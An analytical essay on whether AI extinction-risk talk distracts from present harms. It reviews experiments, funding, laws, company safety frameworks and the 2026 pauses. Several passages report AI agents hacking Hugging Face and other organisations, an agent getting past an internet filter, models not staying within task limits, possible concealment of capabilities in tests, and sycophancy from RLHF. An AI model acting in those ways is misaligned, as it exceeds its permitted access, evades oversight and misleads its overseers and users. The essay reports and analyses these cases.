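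They find the first checkpoint more promising. The most worried people also recommend not building one, as the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows. But this works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and can cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. AI models have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and methods for explaining what happens inside a model can produce convincing but wrong explanations. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, when much less money was at stake than there would be just before superintelligence.

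Pinker's own record shows how hard recognition can be. In 2023, according to Alexander, he pointed out that AI systems couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and doubted they would improve exponentially. In September 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter to Alexander. He still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. But his confidence that nobody would hand over power without proper testing depended on developers being careful, and he now says they have been less careful than he expected.

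People also need to have a way to act when they reach a checkpoint. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi strongly supports the letter in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and says that limiting the request in this way allowed people to sign while disagreeing about whether it was time to intervene.

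Someone who wants to wait and intervene later should find this letter attractive, because a country can't inspect a rival's data centres next year unless somebody has already worked out how inspections would function and persuaded the rival to accept them. The checkpoints argument is therefore a reason both to postpone some restrictions and to start building the means of imposing them.

### Rules that keep the "if"

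An if-then commitment is one way to prepare without deciding in advance who is right. People set a rule beforehand that if an AI system shows a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place. Unlike the if-and-then reasoning Nordmann describes, which starts with a condition and later treats it as met, an if-then commitment remains conditional. If the capability never appears, the rule never requires the safeguards.

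Consider a made-up rule about AI systems that can do AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. Independent testers keep a secret set of 20 research tasks, each of which takes a skilled engineer about a week. The rule is:

*If a system completes at least 10 of the 20 tasks without human help, then its developer may not use it to train other systems until a person has to approve every change to the training process, and the testers have confirmed that staff can shut down all running copies within ten minutes.*

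A system that completes six tasks can keep working as before. If its successor completes twelve, the developer has to stop using it for training until both safeguards work. A sceptic who is sure that no system will ever complete ten can accept the rule, since on that view the developer will only ever have to run the tests. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years can accept it too, though they may want a lower threshold.

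Lead time also matters. Suppose the safeguards take six months to build and must be ready when the best system's score reaches ten. If the score rises by one task a month, work on them should begin when it reaches four. If it rises by two a month, the developer would have to begin before any system could do a single task, so a rule that waits for test results would start the work too late. Such rules work least well when progress is fast or sudden, which is when people most need them.

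Deferring part of the cost can justify preparation that would otherwise be too expensive. In the earlier case, *p* was 1% and acting now gained 4 for an extra cost of 5. If designing the tests and safeguards costs 1 today and the other 4 is due only when a system crosses the threshold, which has a 20% chance of happening, the expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. Preparing is then worthwhile, provided the safeguards still prevent 50% of the loss despite starting later. If they prevented only 25%, the gain over acting late would fall to 1.5, less than the expected cost.

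The rule still requires judgement about the future. Somebody had to think through how automated research could go wrong before choosing that capability to test, and a less imaginative rule-maker might have chosen a harmless one. A system might also perform badly in the test because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it, or because it was concealing what it could do. And a rule that binds one company may only let a competitor take the lead. Several companies have put such rules into their safety frameworks, but because they write the rules themselves, they can change them when a system gets close to the threshold.

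If legislators rely on such rules alone, they also add no protection against present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that laws could in principle become a distraction if they placed burdens on AI companies only once future capabilities had appeared, although they saw little sign of politicians doing this. Under such a law, a company whose current product wrongly denied people medical treatment would have no new duties until some later product could do research. Legislators can avoid this by passing the conditional rule together with duties that apply immediately.

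## Does attention to extinction reduce concern for present harms?

Political scientists have tested whether warnings of extinction reduce ordinary readers' concern about present harms, and found little sign that they do, at least in the few minutes after reading. The effect on editors, funders and legislators is much harder to test, and critics worry at least as much about these groups.

### What readers of extinction headlines thought afterwards

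Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

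The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up a problem's probability with its severity. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

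| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
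| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at that threshold three or four would probably look significant even if none were true, so they adjusted the P values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

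People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their concern about present harms mostly rose slightly or stayed the same. The exception was the May result on impact, where they rated present harms 0.42 points less significant, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Critics fear this kind of effect because a biased hiring system may look trivial beside the end of humanity.

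The June experiment is the best reason to doubt that result. It was larger, and the difference on the same question was small and in the opposite direction. A range calculated from the unadjusted P value of 0.45 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the June result is compatible with a small distracting effect but not with one as large as in May. The experiments did differ in other ways. Half the participants in May were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen present harm, whereas in June everyone rated all of them.

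In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which would be surprising if they were imagining a catastrophe for all humanity. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings don't quite show this, because someone can worry more about a house fire than a burglary even if they think the burglary is more likely.

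### What the experiments leave open

Critics of extinction talk object to years of coverage, but the experiments tested the effect of only five headlines. The participants had also lived through 2023, when the extinction statement and the pause letter were in the news. If that coverage had already reduced concern about present harms, it would have done so in both the treatment and control groups, and the experiments would have shown no difference between them.

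The ratings also didn't require participants to choose between concerns. A participant could give high ratings to both extinction and discrimination, but a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose. Richards and colleagues based their version of the distraction argument on this kind of scarcity. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes and to say how much other social problems mattered, but their test of the argument relies on the ratings.

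Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms. They treat the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open the effects on the political agenda, research funding and regulation. When the university announced the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a weaker claim than the study's title makes.

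Arvind Narayanan had once made the distraction argument. He changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out, and said on its release that he had been wrong. He thought the evidence was against a distraction effect on either individual opinions or the coalitions that lobby for laws. As an example, he cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where he thought people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination had helped each other without wanting to work together.

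The experiments also provide little evidence about the opposite complaint, that talk of present harms makes people take extinction less seriously. Some people who fear extinction believe that arguments about bias have made the Trump administration hostile to anything called AI safety.

The June experiment partly replicated the earlier two, but the same team ran all three before AI extinction risk became front-page news. A replication by other researchers would be more useful now. Participants in 2026 have heard the warnings about extinction from people who build AI systems, which could make the warnings more believable and any distraction from present harms stronger.

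### Searches and grants after 2023

At the end of 2023, Grunewald tried to measure, outside the laboratory, whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms. He works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked at Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and government policy. He also compared AI with environmentalism, where people who worry about climate catastrophe and people who worry about air pollution rarely accuse each other of being a distraction.

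For the searches, Grunewald used data from January 2022 onwards and tried to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. When searches about AI extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by about 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He admitted that this was weak evidence, because the method works only if no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search. A widely read article that mentioned both extinction and bias would be enough to distort the results.

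His grant figures are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Ford's grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These donors had not lost interest. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these before the extinction statement. The figures also leave out donors who might have started funding such work but chose extinction risk instead.

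Grunewald did count one of his examples as some evidence that attention to extinction crowds out present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to extinction. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, and Grunewald thought this was reasonable for a summit on global risks.

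His policy evidence has aged worst, because he relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The search figures have changed too. According to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?*, Google searches asking whether AI will kill us all rose by more than 5,000% in September 2026 compared with the month before, and searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, since a rise of 5,000% could mean going from 20 searches to 1,020. They do show that interest in extinction jumped suddenly. To find out whether this distracted anyone from present harms, a researcher would need the same month's figures for searches about discrimination, deepfakes and other such harms.

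### The hacks and the resignation

The jump in September followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic after four months there. Coxon, a Cambridge-trained mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post on X received more than 125 million views.

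Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hacks that summer were the better-grounded reason for concern, yet produced only a "smattering of headlines". They say the coverage was "orders of magnitude" below what Coxon later received, which would mean at least a hundred times less, but they give no count of articles or broadcasts. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* similarly says, also without a count, that Coxon "lit a match" to developments that had not caught the world's attention on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the difference was very large, but their evidence doesn't establish the multiple.

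Narayanan and Kapoor say the difference is partly because newspapers report hacking every day and this attack did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction is much easier to feel strongly about. But that can't be the whole explanation, because earlier warnings of extinction did not have this effect. In Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, Nate Soares, who has given such warnings for years, says the message "never broke containment until now". The film director Daniel Roher had also expected his March 2026 documentary about AI risk to have more impact than it did.

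Narayanan and Kapoor think two things had changed. People who worked on AI safety were frustrated that the hacks had received so little attention, and were eager to talk to journalists as soon as something newsworthy happened. The public also learned that many executives thought AI might well kill everyone and were building it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there was a coordinated campaign, though some supporters of faster AI development suspect one.

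The order of events counts against the distraction argument. Coxon resigned after the hacks, so coverage of his resignation can't explain why newspapers had neglected them in July and August. That coverage later seems to have drawn attention to the hacks. Coxon brought them up in interviews. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* cited the hacks and his warning together as a reason to "regulate aggressively". An executive at a cybersecurity company told Hindustan Times that the Anthropic posts and the Hugging Face attack had together led his customers to start preparing for a breach.

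This is good evidence that a frightening forecast can draw attention to a related incident, but much weaker evidence that it can draw attention to harms that have less to do with rogue machines. A reader who learns about the hacks because of Coxon may learn nothing about a welfare office that wrongly cuts off people's benefits.

Critics also complain about the press coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, says that the press spent weeks telling the public that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everybody. Coxon had not said this about existing systems. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", and said that the worst current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger also said that current models were not an extinction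 threat. If many reports left this out, they turned a warning about future systems into news about present ones, which is what Nordmann objects to.

Emily Bender told Prospect that she was troubled by "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, journalists treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they are hopeful or terrified, while ignoring its critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". This crowding out could happen even if the number of stories about present harms stayed the same, because the people who know most about those harms would have less influence on the coverage. Researchers could check for it by counting whom the stories quote.

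### How much AI matters to voters

Even after September, few American voters seem to have treated AI as a priority. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports an October Gallup poll in which the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in other Gallup polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or the advance of technology as the country's most important problem.

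Many more people express concern when a pollster asks about AI directly. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said so. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll taken on 18–21 September. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as high concern with low salience, meaning that people worry about AI when asked about it, but hardly anyone ranks it above other problems.

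Fear of extinction from AI is therefore unlikely to have displaced climate change or healthcare among voters' concerns. The polls also give little sign that it has displaced other worries about AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October, about three weeks after Coxon resigned. Half said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. The share who were very concerned about people being unable to find work had risen from 44% in July to 48%.

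But fear about work may have little to do with the extinction debate. The same survey found rapidly growing worry about fuel prices, which the war had pushed up, and a bad economy makes people worry about jobs with or without AI. The fear of automation was also already growing. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. The polls rule out a sudden collapse in concern about present harms, but not a smaller effect.

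Because AI is a low priority for voters, they also put little pressure on legislators to deal with either extinction risk or present harms. This gives companies and campaigners more influence over which AI bills pass. If talk of extinction does distract from present harms in a way that affects policy, this is more likely to happen in meetings between these groups and politicians than among the public.

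### What legislators did

The legislative record of 2025 and 2026 is more mixed than it would be if discussion of extinction dominated lawmaking. In that case, we would expect new laws about catastrophic risk and few about present harms.

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire workers. From those two decisions alone, someone could reasonably have thought that concern about catastrophe was crowding out concern for workers' rights.

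But Newsom objected to the employment bill because he thought it restricted businesses too broadly, and that objection didn't depend on concern about extinction. The day he vetoed it, he signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. California has since banned employers from relying only on AI to fire workers. Its legislators evidently had time for both subjects, although they might have passed that ban sooner without the frontier-model law.

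New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-model laws. Fear of catastrophe very probably helped produce all three, since they deal largely with disasters that haven't happened. But this influence was a distraction only if it also led legislators to drop or weaken something else. Illinois had already passed a law against a present harm, discrimination by AI in employment, before it passed its frontier-model law. The employment law took effect in January 2026.

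The European Union is a better example for critics. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products. These duties are some of the most important protections against present harms in any AI law. Meanwhile the EU kept its duties for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have to assess large-scale risks. If the distraction argument is right, we would expect this combination.

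However, the European Commission gave other reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses. Governments often postpone rules for such reasons in fields where nobody talks about extinction. The same amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, which is a response to a present harm.

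To connect von der Leyen's 2023 remarks about extinction to the postponement, Kayser-Bril would need evidence such as minutes or letters in which officials or lobbyists argued that the EU should deal with catastrophic risks instead of AI hiring systems. If they argued only about cost and competition, extinction talk was probably not the cause.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could learn most about the press by counting how many AI stories cover each subject. They could take a random sample from the same newspapers and broadcasters for every week since 2022, and have readers who don't know the study's purpose sort the stories. The weeks around Coxon's resignation would be especially useful, because the resignation produced a sudden rise in extinction coverage when discrimination and fraud had presumably not become less common.

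They would have to decide beforehand what counts as distraction. Suppose a newspaper published 100 stories about AI in August, 40 of them about present harms, and 200 in September, 50 of them about present harms. The share about present harms fell from 40% to 25%, but the number rose by ten. A fall in the number would be much better evidence of distraction than a fall in the share. A comparison between newspapers that covered the resignation heavily and similar ones that covered it little would be better still.

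To look for distraction among funders, someone could extend Grunewald's table to 2026 and include donors who work mainly on extinction risk. Both kinds of funding can grow even while one takes money from the other, so researchers would also need to ask donors what they would have funded otherwise. Giving $1 million to work on superintelligence is an example of distraction if the money would have gone to work on biased policing, but not if it would have gone to an art museum.

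Legislators' time is easier to observe than their motives, so researchers could record how many hours each committee spent on each AI bill, and whether bills about present harms failed more often when the same committee was handling one about catastrophic risk. They could also run an experiment on legislative staff, giving some a briefing on extinction risk and others a briefing of the same length on an unrelated subject, then asking all of them to divide a fixed number of hearing days among several AI problems. The fixed number of days would force staff to choose between problems, whereas participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate every problem highly.

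## Does existential-risk thinking shape what AI companies do?

Talk of extinction could change what AI companies build even if it doesn't sway voters or legislators, because some of the people who run those companies believe it. Grba asserts that speculation about AI "drives AI industry practices", but he doesn't measure the effect. To support the misdirection charge, a critic has to show that the companies would have acted differently, and better, if nobody in them had worried about extinction.

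### Why the founders started

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later he said that human extinction would probably happen eventually, that technology would likely play a part, and that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its dangers to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he thought it important that people could be comfortable with it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, it agreed to create a board to review safety and ethics. This was an unusual condition, so the worry affected the sale, but the agreement doesn't show that the board changed anything.

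The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. On 25 May 2015, three months after his public warning about superhuman machine intelligence, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might compromise "the safety of humanity", according to an email that OpenAI later published.

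The public announcement in December was much milder. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and did not mention extinction. The emails are probably better evidence of Altman's motives because he wasn't writing for the public. But he had a reason to stress the danger in them, because he wanted the support of a rich man who was already afraid of AI.

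Musk also feared Google. In 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by Toby Ord's definition. But Musk might have written much the same thing if he simply disliked a powerful rival.

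Anthropic grew out of a dispute within OpenAI. In 2017 Dario Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, Amodei led a faction that wanted more caution, usually lost to colleagues who put the business first, and left OpenAI. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and about a dozen other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. They believed that language models would keep improving almost without limit as they were trained with more computing power, and that this made strong safeguards necessary.

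Given these histories, fear of future AI very likely helped create two of the leading companies. Whether this was a distortion depends on whether Altman was right that nobody could stop AI. If he was, the realistic alternative to OpenAI was a Google with less competition, or a different rival with less interest in safety. If he was wrong, he added a competitor to a race that might have stayed slow, and Amodei then added another. A careful company doesn't remove its careless rivals, so it reduces the danger only if it stays ahead of them, persuades them to follow its example, or helps get laws passed that bind them all.

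### From a safety experiment to a product

OpenAI's safety team in July 2017 consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. A month earlier the two of them had published a method with colleagues that included Legg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. The method repeats four steps:

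1. The system tries the task, and the program saves short clips of its attempts.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts such choices.
4. The system adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

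P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's score or raises B's. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback. People had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did, which made the method practical.

Christiano and colleagues mention concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of them. (In RL, or reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards.) The team also wanted systems that would be useful in the real world, a goal that someone with no interest in superintelligence could share. Christiano has said he hoped a simple method would make it easier to study harder problems, such as judging work that people can't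 evaluate unaided.

Five years later, OpenAI used human feedback to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method, in which people compared the model's answers instead of video clips. Raters found the new model, InstructGPT, gave more appropriate answers than GPT-3 and kept more reliably to limits stated in the instructions. Training from human feedback is now a standard way to turn a language model into a product.

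People worried about extinction disagree about whether this was good for safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online discussion soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against a critic who shared his fears about extinction. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed more than half of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good examples of conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic replied that among other companies focused on building more capable AI, only Anthropic had set up such training, and it employed many of the same people.

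Christiano and the critic were closer than they had seemed once they agreed on what counted as AI investment. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2% to 5% of the total. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Even the higher guess is a small effect for such a famous product.

This is good evidence that existential-risk thinking influenced what companies build, but poor evidence of distortion, because the method also makes existing products follow instructions better, which helps users regardless of extinction risk. The method does have drawbacks for users. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, complain that alignment research has overlooked side effects such as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A system that learns from people's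 approval can learn to flatter them, whether or not its developers were worried about extinction.

### What the safety rules cover

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that consist largely of if-then commitments about dangerous capabilities. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, observes that these frameworks have converged on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control over AI. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so they don't oblige a company to act if its model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing or jobs.

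Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

The choice of areas, especially the inclusion of loss of control, shows the influence of existential-risk thinking. Weapons and cyberattacks are less clear evidence, since governments would worry about them even if they had no concept of superintelligence. The omission of discrimination doesn't by itself show that companies neglect it, because they can deal with it through usage rules, product tests or their legal departments.

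A company could easily write this kind of rule for discrimination, even if discrimination builds up gradually and depends on how customers use a model. For example, the rule could bar the company from selling a model for hiring if it rejects qualified applicants from one racial group at least five percentage points more often than those from another, until the company has closed the gap. NVIDIA's framework shows that at least one company thought it could include discrimination. Silva is therefore right that the others chose to leave it out, and they made that choice without consulting the people it affects.

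### What happened at the thresholds

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

Existential-risk reasoning can support either policy. A company might stop because it thinks the next model could be catastrophic, or continue because it thinks a careless rival will build it anyway, as Altman argued in 2015. A company that cared only about revenue would also have preferred the new policy, so the change is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. It does show that a voluntary promise to pause is unreliable when competitors haven't made the same promise.

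Companies also have a lot of discretion over whether a model has reached a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements may well be consistent, since helping experts isn't the same as making a new kind of weapon possible. But Anthropic made this judgment itself, and would have had to pay for the extra safeguards if it had decided otherwise.

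On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which is the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

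The threshold affected the product but did not stop its release. This is hard to call a distraction from present harms, because criminals already break into hospitals and banks, and OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Someone who fears extinction has more reason to object, because if a company can release a model two days after declaring it Critical, safety depends heavily on whether the restrictions work.

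### Incidents or scenarios

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work on several occasions.

| When | Company | What it stopped | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
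| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations; its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| Late September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task |

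The order of events suggests that incidents prompted most of these decisions. News reports disagree about which incident led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Only the early August pause began with a judgment about what a model might be able to do, and even that came less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

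Extinction scenarios probably affected how seriously the companies took the incidents. An agent that asks another company's chatbot a question does very little damage, and most software firms would fix the filter and carry on. OpenAI's decision to stop nearly all work with its most capable models makes more sense if its staff were thinking about how a more capable agent might exploit the same flaw. They may also have been thinking about politicians, since a senator had begun investigating the company earlier that month.

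When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, mainly because of what future systems might do, no leading laboratory agreed. In 2026 the scenarios were much the same, but the companies had had incidents of their own, and they paused. The scenarios alone were therefore not enough to bring about a pause. Nobody has seen how these companies would respond to such incidents if they had never heard of the scenarios.

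The written promises seem to have mattered less than either. Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments about six months after dropping its promise to pause, and has since delayed the main training of its next model. These pauses are weak support for the critics' charge of misdirection, because agents that break into other people's computers are a present problem, and pausing to fix security addresses it.

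### What researchers publish

Research papers give some idea of what companies consider worth studying. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "addictive".

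Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. Only 4% of company papers dealt with risky uses, compared with 6% of university papers. After adjusting for how many authors came from each institution, Strauss and colleagues counted eight company papers on misinformation and nine on medicine. No paper from either group examined whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

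Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and existential-risk ideas, which treat the model itself as the source of danger. Their figures can't separate the two causes. A company facing lawsuits has an obvious reason not to publish research on the harm its product does, even if nobody there believes in superintelligence. The universities published only slightly more on these subjects, which suggests something besides company ideology is involved. Strauss and colleagues reply that existential-risk philosophy has spread to universities too, but they don't measure this.

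Comparing companies would help identify the cause. If existential-risk thinking were the main cause, Anthropic should neglect these subjects more than Meta, whose leaders have been much less worried about extinction. If the main cause were commercial, the two companies should neglect them to a similar degree. The published table combines all five companies, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study did not separate company papers from university papers. The share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share about ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. By 2025 there were slightly more safety papers (1,282) than ethics papers (1,213). In their abstracts, 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182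 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Some of this follows from how the categories were defined. Under Silva's instructions, papers about social bias in language models usually went in the ethics category, so safety papers were bound to mention it less often. Silva acknowledges this problem and so also checked the wording of each abstract separately from its category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures had caused harm, for instance to speakers of African American English.

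The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, although Silva thinks that safety is overshadowing ethics. Safety research grew much faster, and ethics research might have grown more if safety had attracted fewer researchers.

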